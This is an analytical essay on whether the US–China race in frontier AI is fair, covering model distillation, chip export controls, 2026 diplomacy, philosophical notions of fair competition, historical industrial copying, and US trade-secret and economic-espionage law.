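# Is the US–China Race to Superintelligence a Fair Competition? Espionage, Copying and Export Controls in Frontier AI

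## The contest between American and Chinese AI developers

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. They write prose and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by themselves. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and American officials now accuse Chinese companies of evading those restrictions and copying American models. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba's AI unit among half a dozen companies accused of copying. The Chinese government calls the accusations unfounded.

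Judging whether the contest is fair requires some knowledge of how developers build these models, because a rival can take different things at different steps.

### How a frontier model is made

A developer starts by collecting text, code and images, much of it from the public internet. It removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each kind of data to keep. It also pays people, often specialists, to write problems and worked answers. Because anyone can gather the public text, the parts worth taking are the material the developer paid for and its knowledge of which filters and mixtures worked. An employee who changes jobs remembers much of that knowledge.

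Pre-training comes next. A model is a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which start at random values. A training program feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations at six times the number of weights times the number of fragments. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion fragments would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, if every weight is used for every fragment (many current models use only some). On 20,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would last nearly six months.

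Those six months produce a file of model weights that fits on a hard drive. At one or two bytes per weight, the file is one or two terabytes, and anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model. A single working copy needs only a few servers, though serving millions of customers takes far more. Instead of the weights, a rival could take the code that keeps thousands of chips working in step, or just the ideas behind the design. It could also get compute, meaning chips and time on them, by buying chips under license, smuggling them, or renting machines in a third country.

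After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Developers show it good answers, then give it tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a test, and adjust the weights to make successful approaches more likely. The tasks and checking programs cost a lot to build, and a thief could copy them like any other files. A developer can also get the good answers from somebody else's model. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. It is an ordinary technique, and the dispute is over doing it without permission.

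The last stage is serving, in which the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets customers send questions through an app or a programming interface (API), which allows one program to query another automatically. Customers never receive the weights, but they do receive the answers, and a customer with enough API accounts can collect millions of them. Some developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which leaves little to steal.

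What a rival gains from theft, copying or smuggling varies a lot. Stolen weights give it one finished model, which newer models will overtake, while the know-how behind that model helps it build the next one. Training on a model's answers gives a rival some of the model's abilities, but not the model itself. A buyer of smuggled chips breaks a trade restriction without copying anyone's model, and whether that is unfair depends partly on what one thinks of the restriction.

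### The companies and their governments

The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Nvidia, also American, designs the chips that most of them want. In China, the technology groups Alibaba and ByteDance make the Qwen models and the Doubao chatbot, respectively. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu AI (called Z.AI abroad) and MiniMax are younger and smaller than those two groups.

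These businesses make money in different ways. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, Zhipu gets more than 60% of its revenue from installing AI for other companies, and MiniMax gets roughly 70% of its revenue from API sales abroad. According to the same article, Alibaba gives Qwen away to bring customers to its cloud service, and DeepSeek publishes its models to attract researchers.

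The American government buys AI from the industry and decides which chips companies may export. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In that period, the defence contractor Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, then mainly a supplier of training data, won one worth $249 million.

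Beijing steers its AI industry more openly. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. At a press conference in early December 2026, the industry ministry put the core AI sector at more than 6,600 companies and 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion), as reported in 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. The state's data agency has supported 106 industry consortia in assembling training data. Officials review models before release, as The Cipher Brief notes. At least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times.

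None of this shows that an official ordered any particular company to copy anything. A company can accept state help with its data and still decide entirely on its own to query a competitor's model.

### Whether there is a race to superintelligence

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreement that any such system exists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, which The Cipher Brief's article defines as the ability to replace human cognitive labour.

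The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI of every kind. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that Americans had just invented it (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). A day later he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), repeating what he had said about AI in September. Official talk of an "SI race" is therefore good evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead in AI, but weak evidence that either state is pursuing superintelligence in the strict sense.

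Washington clearly sees a race. "We must stay ahead," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November, in the interview that Frudd reports. Some current and former AI lab staff make a stronger claim, about systems much closer to superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds "powerful AI" first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. Both warnings rest on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, in which AI might at some point improve so suddenly that whoever reaches that point first stays ahead permanently. Transformer's article describes how that idea took hold among Biden administration officials.

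But nearly all of these statements are American, so evidence of whether China is racing too has to come from what Chinese companies and ministries do. Some of that evidence does point to work at the frontier. According to The Straits Times, Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost matched the leading American models. 24 Chasa reports that the Chinese industry ministry's plans include fundamental algorithms, brain-inspired AI and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will behave. These plans suggest that the government wants more than cheap software for its factories.

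The opposing argument is that China mostly wants AI in use, at low cost and on equipment that nobody can cut off. The Cipher Brief's article argues that Chinese companies rarely compete on frontier quality, preferring to be "good enough" and win on price and speed to market. It cites more than 100 million daily users for Doubao, over 700 million downloads for Qwen, and China's 54% share of the world's new industrial robots. The article also rejects the idea of a finish line, because AI improves continuously and no single threshold confers a permanent advantage. Consistent with this focus on use, the ministry reports that more than 30% of large industrial enterprises in China already use AI, under a programme that began only in late 2025. The ministry is also pushing for high-performance chips as part of China's effort to become self-reliant. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for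 the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, as Chinese companies try to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Download counts and robot installations show that China deploys AI on a large scale, but they do not rule out an interest in the frontier, since a country can pursue both. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese emphasis on "other axes of progress" to industry constraints as well as to Beijing's policy. If companies focus on efficiency because they cannot get enough chips, that focus is weak evidence of what they would do with more.

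The most defensible reading is probably that companies on both sides compete at or near the frontier, that the American government has declared a race, and that there is little public evidence of a Chinese state drive toward superintelligence in particular. The complaints about copying still matter under this reading. If anything, a company that aims for "good enough" at a low price has more use for a shortcut than one that aims to be first. But the stakes are lower in an ordinary commercial contest, where the victim of copying loses some sales and some of its lead. People who believe superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage think copying could determine who dominates the century, so they will accept much harsher countermeasures.

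Transformer's article argues that American technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China because it benefited their businesses. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, said of Washington. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over the misuse of its users' data, that restrictions on areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance AI's greatest risk in an essay against safety regulation. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's second inauguration to tell him that America must win "the AI War". The Pentagon was one of Scale's customers. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his thesis, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5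 billion.

All this shows that the story was useful to the people who told it. It doesn't show that the story is false, and the article concedes that some of them are "true believers with legitimate concerns". There is decent evidence for that concession. Several of the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022 came from research institutes and government commissions, and one, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford; the controls arrived a month before ChatGPT did. Amodei is a mixed case. Export controls hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his support for them costs him nothing. But in a 2026 essay he also asked for more regulation of his own industry and promised to slow Anthropic's development of its most advanced models, which is not what one would expect from a man using China only to keep regulators away. (Trump dismissed his warnings as "a hoax";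 Beijing called them "fearmongering" and accused American laboratories of "malicious competition".)

Transformer also declares an interest. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), paid for some of the institutes that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. The author was therefore criticising institutes backed by Transformer's own funder, which counts somewhat in the article's favour.

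The article also records that the premise of a race has been used to justify nearly opposite policies. It was used to justify holding China back under Biden and deregulating at home under Trump, so accepting that there is a race does not settle what to do about it.

### Relations in December 2026

The two governments are now negotiating about AI while restricting each other's trade in the inputs it needs. Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September 2026 for economic talks that also covered AI. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

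The two governments use different names for their dialogue on AI. The White House said that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text as calling the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text as calling them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral talks alongside it.

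Bessent said on 10 November that the United States expected the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

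Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination so that AI "always remains under human control". At the same summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation. The Chinese account of their meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

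The next day, Bessent reported the most concrete result, saying both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The incident channel was also unfinished at the time of the summit, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Under the September announcement, another round of the dialogue was due by November, but it is unclear whether one took place apart from the leaders' own meeting.

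In early December the two governments are still sending mixed signals. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The same day China's commerce ministry accused Washington of years of malicious pressure through export controls and sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Çin Ticaret Bakanlığı sözcüsü ABD'nin ticari uyarısını içişlerine müdahale saydı*. Trump and Xi expect to meet this month for a fourth time, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

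## What would make a contest between states fair

Both governments say they want fair play. In a memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale and promised to protect "free and fair market competition". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats that promise as a limit on his offer to share American AI with the world. In response to the memo, China's embassy in Washington said that China had always sought progress through "cooperation and healthy competition", according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). When American security agencies repeated the accusation in September, the Chinese commerce ministry replied that Washington was seeking a monopoly on computing power and trying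 to suppress competition, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

People use "fair" for at least four different things, and the same act can be fair in one sense and unfair in another.

### Four meanings of fairness

Many people call a contest fair when everybody keeps to the same rules. On this view, both sides must have accepted the rules, by signing a treaty or agreeing to a contract, and the rules must bind them equally. The contestants don't have to be equally strong, so a grandmaster can play a beginner fairly. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory behind the September accusations, relies on this meaning when it describes companies using middlemen to get around terms of use. Beijing relies on it too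 when it complains of double standards, because a double standard doesn't bind both sides equally.

Others want the contestants to start from comparable positions, which is why boxing has weight classes. This kind of fairness applies to the contest as a whole, so a single move can widen or narrow the gap but can't be fair or unfair by itself. The Chinese complaint about computing power makes most sense as an objection to unequal starting positions, since a company that cannot buy the best chips starts well behind one that can.

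Fairness can also mean that people get what their own work has earned. Kratsios appealed to this idea when he wrote that "there is nothing innovative about systemically extracting and copying the innovations of American industry" (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*).

A different complaint is free-riding, which means benefiting from something costly without paying a share of the cost. Fedasiuk (2026) makes this charge in the title of *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, the American agencies make it too, warning that Chinese models keep closing the gap without comparable spending on research. A company that bought a rival's finished model at full price would not be free-riding, but it couldn't claim to have earned the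 model's abilities through its own research.

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic argument against free-riding in 1955. When people restrict their own freedom under common rules in a joint enterprise, he argued, those who benefit owe the others the same restraint. Researchers who publish their findings and read each other's are in something like a joint enterprise. Companies that keep their models secret from one another are not, at least as far as those models go, so Hart's argument gives them little help. (By this standard DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their weights, arguably contribute more to the common stock than OpenAI does.)

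In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath points out that competition is usually bad for the competitors. If one runner trains three hours a day, a less talented one has to train four, and then the first has to match that. The most talented runner still wins, but everyone has worked much harder. Society tolerates this because spectators get a better race and, in business, customers get lower prices. Heath calls a competition healthy when these benefits to outsiders outweigh the competitors' losses. Steroid use spreads among athletes the same way extra training does, but it damages their health, so sports bodies ban it.

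"Healthy competition" in Heath's sense supports the Chinese embassy's position fairly well, because cheap models that anyone can download greatly benefit outsiders, however their makers came by them. The United States has to answer that copying reduces the incentive to fund the next expensive model, so outsiders lose later.

Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries*, is more skeptical that a contest can excuse harmful conduct. His extreme case is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, then executed him and each defeated faction of the Revolution with the same professional detachment. Applbaum examines the arguments people in adversarial roles use to defend themselves, including the rules of the game and the consent of the other players. According to Heath, he replies to the argument from consent that a used-car buyer may fully expect the dealer to lie about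 the car's defects, but that doesn't entitle the dealer to lie. Similarly, American AI companies surely expect competitors to train on their models' answers, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to it.

### The American charge as an argument

The accusation that China competes unfairly can be set out in four lines:

1. In a fair contest, gains come from one's own work under shared rules.
2. Chinese developers gain substantially by covert taking.
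3. Their state supports it.
4. So the contest is unfair.

The argument includes the premise about state support because its conclusion is about a contest between states. Without that premise, it would show only that certain companies compete unfairly, which is normally a matter for the courts.

The trouble with the opening premise is that nobody builds a frontier model from their own work alone. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that American developers trained on other people's writing, including pirated books. Elon Musk told a federal court in 2026 that distillation was "standard practice", according to Thorbecke's *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (2026). American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building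 a product on a Moonshot model, and Thinking Machines reportedly used the output of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as early training data. The Chinese commerce ministry claims that the United States has "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

The premise can still hold if "own work" includes building on whatever others have published, sold or given away for that purpose. Moonshot released its weights for other developers to build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing ones. The Cursor case is therefore no precedent for what the agencies allege. But training on pirated books still doesn't fit this definition, and an American company that relies on the premise to complain has to accept that it also applies to its own training data.

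Fairness also depends on which rules the two countries share. American companies wrote the terms of use and the American government wrote the export controls, though a customer who opens an account accepts the terms. The two countries do share rules against theft. Both belong to the World Trade Organization, whose agreement on intellectual property obliges members to protect trade secrets, and in 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would knowingly support the theft of commercial secrets by hacking. Distillation, however, is not illegal, as Reuters notes in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an investigation published in The Straits Times. When a developer does it without permission, the clearest wrong is a breach of contract.

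The premise that Chinese developers gain substantially by covert taking can be disputed on whether the gain is substantial or on whether it comes from covert taking. The agencies call distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' strategy. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation but that it was far from the only factor. The premise doesn't require copying to be the only factor, but it does require copying to save enough time or money to change who is ahead, which has to be measured.

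"Covert taking" is a doubtful description of buying a model's answers, since the seller keeps everything it had before. The usual reply is that honest customers don't hide. That is a good reply where a laboratory ran thousands of accounts under false names, and Anthropic alleges that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN. But a false name alone is weak evidence that a customer is copying a model. Some American AI tools are not available in China at all, so a student in Shanghai who wants to try one also needs a middleman. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by Thorbecke, thinks it overblown to suppose that all such accounts serve systematic distillation.

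The premise about the Chinese state is the weakest of the three. The agencies claim only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not imply government support. Reuters went further, finding in a review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers. But developers also use distillation to shrink their own large models into cheaper ones, so an official can promote the technique without telling anyone to open accounts under false names.

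Defenders of the premise can answer that Beijing can no longer claim ignorance. American officials raised unauthorised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the regulators said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Beijing reviews models before release, so it could presumably ask where their training data came from. This makes a reasonable case that Beijing tolerates unauthorised distillation, but doesn't show that it directs or pays for it. A critic could also say that Washington tolerated the pirated books in much the same way.

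Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that only China competes unfairly, or that the United States may respond however it likes. Heath argues that a rival's foul can excuse a foul in return, since a player who refuses to respond in kind may lose, but that it never justifies one. Washington began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and the agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, so the controls cannot have started as a response to them. Chinese companies could more easily offer the excuse that they were responding to the controls, but Beijing doesn't do so because it denies that distillation is a foul.

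### Six cases

Applying the four meanings to particular acts shows how far they come apart.

| Act | Shared rules | Comparable start | Reward for own work | No free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a rival's papers | Fair | Narrows the gap | Fair: using an idea takes work | Fair, if the reader publishes too |
| Hiring its engineer | Fair, unless the engineer brings files | Favours whoever can pay more | Fair: the skill is the engineer's | Doubtful: the rival paid for the training |
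| Buying access under a false name | Unfair: breaks the seller's terms | Narrows the gap | Unfair, as far as the answers replace research | Doubtful: the buyer pays, but not for this use |
| Renting restricted chips abroad where the law allows it | Fair by the letter | Narrows the gap | Fair: the renter still has to train the model | Fair: the renter pays the market price |
| Stealing weights | Unfair | Narrows the gap | Unfair | Unfair |
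| Denying a rival chips | Disputed: no rule that both accept | Widens the gap | Unfair, as far as the lead comes from the denial | Does not apply: nobody takes anything |

The entries assume that the company taking from another is behind. Nobody would defend stealing weights on the ground that it brings the contestants closer together, so comparable starting positions cannot be the only test of fair conduct. Unequal starting positions can still be grounds for complaint about the conditions of the contest.

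Hiring an engineer causes less disagreement in practice than the table might suggest. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and people in its technology industry have long carried know-how from one company to the next. They may use what they remember at a new job, but they may not take files copied from the old one.

Renting chips abroad is harder to judge. Heath objects to "gaming" the rules, which means doing something they don't prohibit but were never meant to permit. His example is an athlete without asthma who uses an inhaler to improve performance. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to chips in November 2026, so it presumably saw such rentals as a gap in the controls. But Heath's argument assumes that the rules serve the contest as a whole, whereas one contestant wrote the export controls to slow the other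 down. It is hard to see why a Chinese company should have to respect their spirit. Obeying the law of the country where the chips are seems to be enough.

People disagree most sharply about buying under a false name, because the buyer often has no honest way to buy. Those who think the refusal to sell is legitimate see the purchase as fraud, while those who think the refusal is unfair see a customer getting around it. On Heath's view, an unfair refusal would at most excuse the deception.

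Of Washington's policies, denying a rival chips is the hardest to defend under Heath's framework. In 1994 associates of the figure skater Tonya Harding had her rival Nancy Kerrigan struck on the leg, and Heath uses the attack to distinguish beating an opponent from handicapping one. A post on the Business Ethics Blog, about phone companies that wanted to keep Verizon out of their market, applies the same distinction to business, arguing that a company may drive its competitors under by being better but may not ethically set out to limit competition. American officials can reply that withholding something a rival never owned is not like injuring her, and that they restrict chips for security reasons. If the security argument succeeds, it removes chips from the commercial contest, and "fair market competition" is then the wrong description of what Washington is protecting.

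### How earlier powers caught up

Rising powers have copied the leading country's industry for centuries, and the United States was very good at it. Doron Ben-Atar's *Trade Secrets* (2004) is a history of how early Americans obtained British technology. Britain had made it a crime to recruit its skilled workers for foreign employers and, from the 1770s, to export textile machinery. In 1787 the Philadelphia merchant Tench Coxe still sent an agent to England for models of the machines, but British officials seized them. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and reconstructed the spinning machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory. About two decades later the Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills, then went home and developed a power loom with the mechanic Paul Moody.

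The American government encouraged this. Coxe joined the Treasury in 1790 and helped Alexander Hamilton prepare the *Report on Manufactures* (1791), which recommended rewarding people who brought valuable foreign improvements to the country. Hamilton knew that other nations prohibited the export of their machines. His recommendation went further than the "awareness" that American agencies now attribute to Beijing. Ben-Atar stresses that the young republic was hypocritical, because its patent law demanded originality while in practice it welcomed copies. From 1793 only American citizens could obtain patents, which left British inventors without protection.

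Ha-Joon Chang, an economist, argues in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) that rich countries now forbid poorer ones the methods by which they themselves became rich. The title comes from Friedrich List, who in 1841 accused Britain of using tariffs to get ahead and then preaching free trade to everyone else. Most of Chang's book concerns tariffs and subsidies, but he also includes poaching workers and smuggling machinery among the ways countries caught up. Under Henry VII, England too had recruited skilled wool workers from the Low Countries.

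This history weakens the American position less than it might seem to. Americans once copied British mills, but copying being common does not make it fair. The rules have also changed, since no treaty obliged Slater's backers to respect British trade secrets. And Chang was writing about poor countries trying to develop. China has the world's second-largest economy and models close to the frontier, so the argument that it needs special leeway to develop is much weaker than it was in 2002.

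The history undermines any claim that copying marks out China, or its political system, as uniquely dishonest. It also suggests that countries that copy turn against copying once they have something to protect. The United States gave foreign authors copyright only in 1891, when it had a publishing industry and popular authors of its own. Thorbecke mentions a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it imposes them, Chinese officials may soon make some of the same arguments as American officials.

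### When fairness is the wrong measure

Some officials talk as though winning matters far more than competing fairly. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Bessent said in September, according to Chen and Li. If that is true, losing fairly would be no comfort, and a government would have some reason to break rules to win. *Fighting Fair* (2015), which discusses military and legal ethics together, presents the dilemma that a sufficiently just end might permit any means, or extreme means might destroy the justice of the end.

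Both sides can argue that survival overrides the rules of a competition. A Chinese official who believes that American superintelligence would leave China at Washington's mercy can use Bessent's reasoning to defend distillation, and could use it to defend stealing weights as well. It is difficult for an American official to make this argument while also complaining that China breaks the rules.

There is also no referee to penalize a foul. The Philosophers' Magazine recalls the football match in which Thierry Henry's handball kept Ireland out of the World Cup. France went to the tournament, even though some philosophers hold that a cheat isn't really playing the game and so cannot win it. Similarly, a Chinese company found to have copied an American model would still have the abilities it gained.

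High stakes don't remove every limit, however. Heath compares business ethics to the Geneva Conventions, and the comparison works for states too. Governments banned poison gas largely because each feared having it used on its own soldiers, not because it led to undeserved victories. For rivals who distrust each other, the useful test of a proposed rule may be whether each side would want it even when behind.

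A contest can also be fair and bad for everyone in it. Heath uses the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does. In his version, each receives 2 if neither acts selfishly and 1 if both do, so both end up worse off when they act selfishly. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each skip a month of safety testing to get ahead. Neither gains ground on the other, and both release systems they understand less well. Neither has cheated, stolen anything or taken advantage of the other's spending, and they might have started from equal positions.

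Sport is a poor guide here. Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, objects that harms people risk voluntarily differ from those they risk involuntarily. Most people whom an AI accident could hurt have not agreed to the risk, as a boxer does by entering the ring, and many of them live in neither the US nor China.

A mutual ban on stealing model weights is one rule that might still suit both governments. Google's threat researchers warn that hackers are increasingly targeting AI companies' assets, for extortion among other motives, according to CNN, and neither government has much to gain from criminals holding a frontier model. But several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so for now the ban would mostly protect American companies. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, most likely chips.

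## What counts as espionage, and what makes it state-backed

American commentators often call unauthorised distillation espionage. The Washington Examiner did so in its headline on Kratsios's memo, although the memo was about companies collecting American models' answers, which is usually closer to breach of contract than to spying. The label affects who responds and how. A company whose customer breaks its terms can close the account or sue, and prosecutors can seek prison for someone who steals trade secrets. None of these measures works well against a foreign intelligence service, so governments turn to sanctions, expulsions and spying of their own.

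### Spying, theft, broken contracts and research

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to know how an American rival taught its model to reason. It can read the rival's papers, try the product, study its job advertisements and talk to its customers. All this is competitive intelligence, which is lawful as long as nobody lies or breaks a promise to get the information. If the developer accepts terms that forbid training on the model's answers but does so anyway, it breaches a contract. If it pays one of the rival's employees to copy the training code, it steals a trade secret. If an intelligence officer pays the employee, the theft is also espionage, which here means a government's covert collection of information that others want to keep secret. No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general, though nearly every country punishes the spies it catches.

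American law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it and it is valuable because others don't know it. Model weights on a guarded server qualify, but published weights do not. The person who obtained the secret must also have used improper means. Under the U.S. Code (2021), these include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it.

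Distillation is hard to classify under these definitions. The seller provides the answers willingly, and learning from them closely resembles reverse engineering. But a customer who signs up under a false name obtains those answers through misrepresentation. The NSA, CISA and FBI also allege that Chinese companies extracted "chain-of-thought" reasoning, the intermediate working that developers often hide from customers. Hidden working is more likely to qualify as a trade secret than an ordinary answer. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a competitor's use of a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. It is unclear whether judges would extend that reasoning to millions of model answers.

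It can also be unclear whether employees who use what they remember from a previous job are stealing trade secrets. The US Justice Department has argued that someone who memorises a trade secret and uses it elsewhere can be guilty of theft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), but the department accepts that people may use the general skills they learned at work. An engineer's memory of which data filters failed at her last laboratory is partly a trade secret and partly general skill.

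### The Economic Espionage Act

Congress created two federal crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both cover stealing, copying or knowingly receiving a trade secret, and attempting or conspiring to do so.

Section 1832 covers ordinary trade-secret theft. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner, and that the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum sentence is ten years.

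To convict someone of economic espionage under Section 1831, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent of one. The benefit can be economic, strategic or reputational. Prosecutors don't have to prove any harm to the owner or any link to commerce. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, an organisation can be fined up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided. For the weights of a frontier model, three times the value would be much more than $10 million.

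A private Chinese company counts as part of a foreign government only if it has a substantial connection to that government, such as state control, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government link mattered in the case of Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer whom customs officers stopped at a Chicago airport in 2007 with a one-way ticket to China and more than 1,000 company documents. She had also worked for a Chinese company that developed telecommunications equipment for the armed forces. In 2012 a judge convicted her of trade-secret theft but acquitted her of economic espionage, because prosecutors had not proved that she meant or knew the secrets would benefit the Chinese government.

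Prosecutors won convictions on both charges against Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for drink-can coatings while seeking a Chinese state talent award, and Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who stole AI secrets.

Because section 1831 depends on the thief's state of mind, a conviction is weaker evidence of Beijing's involvement than the term "economic espionage" suggests. No official has to have ordered the theft, paid for it or even known about it. But an ordinary theft charge does not rule out a government's involvement, since prosecutors may have chosen the crime they could prove.

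The act also exempts lawful activity by the American government. Since 2021, China's criminal law has likewise set a separate penalty for stealing or supplying commercial secrets for any foreign organisation or person, so Chinese prosecutors don't need to show a link to a foreign government.

### How far a state can be involved

"State-backed" can describe anything from espionage a government ordered to espionage it merely tolerated. In 2012, the security scholar Jason Healey divided state responsibility for cyberattacks into ten levels, but six are enough for AI.

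| Level | What the government does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Run by an agency | Its own officers plan and carry out the taking | The officers' identities, their orders, or equipment belonging to their unit |
| Directed | It tells a company, contractor or individual what to take | Instructions that match what went missing |
| Funded or rewarded | It pays for the taking or the results, knowing how they came about | Contracts, grants or prizes, and proof of what officials knew |
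| Tolerated | It knows, could stop it, and lets it continue | A warning that reached officials, and no action afterwards |
| Merely known about | Officials are aware, but nobody has shown that they could have stopped it | Messages or reports that reached officials |
| Only beneficial | It gains, and officials may know nothing | The gain itself |

An act is state-backed if a government runs it, directs it or knowingly pays for it. Tolerating theft may deserve blame, but it is not backing, and merely knowing about the theft is a less serious charge. International law has a stricter test for treating an act as a state's own. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because the US government had not controlled the operations in which they committed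 them.

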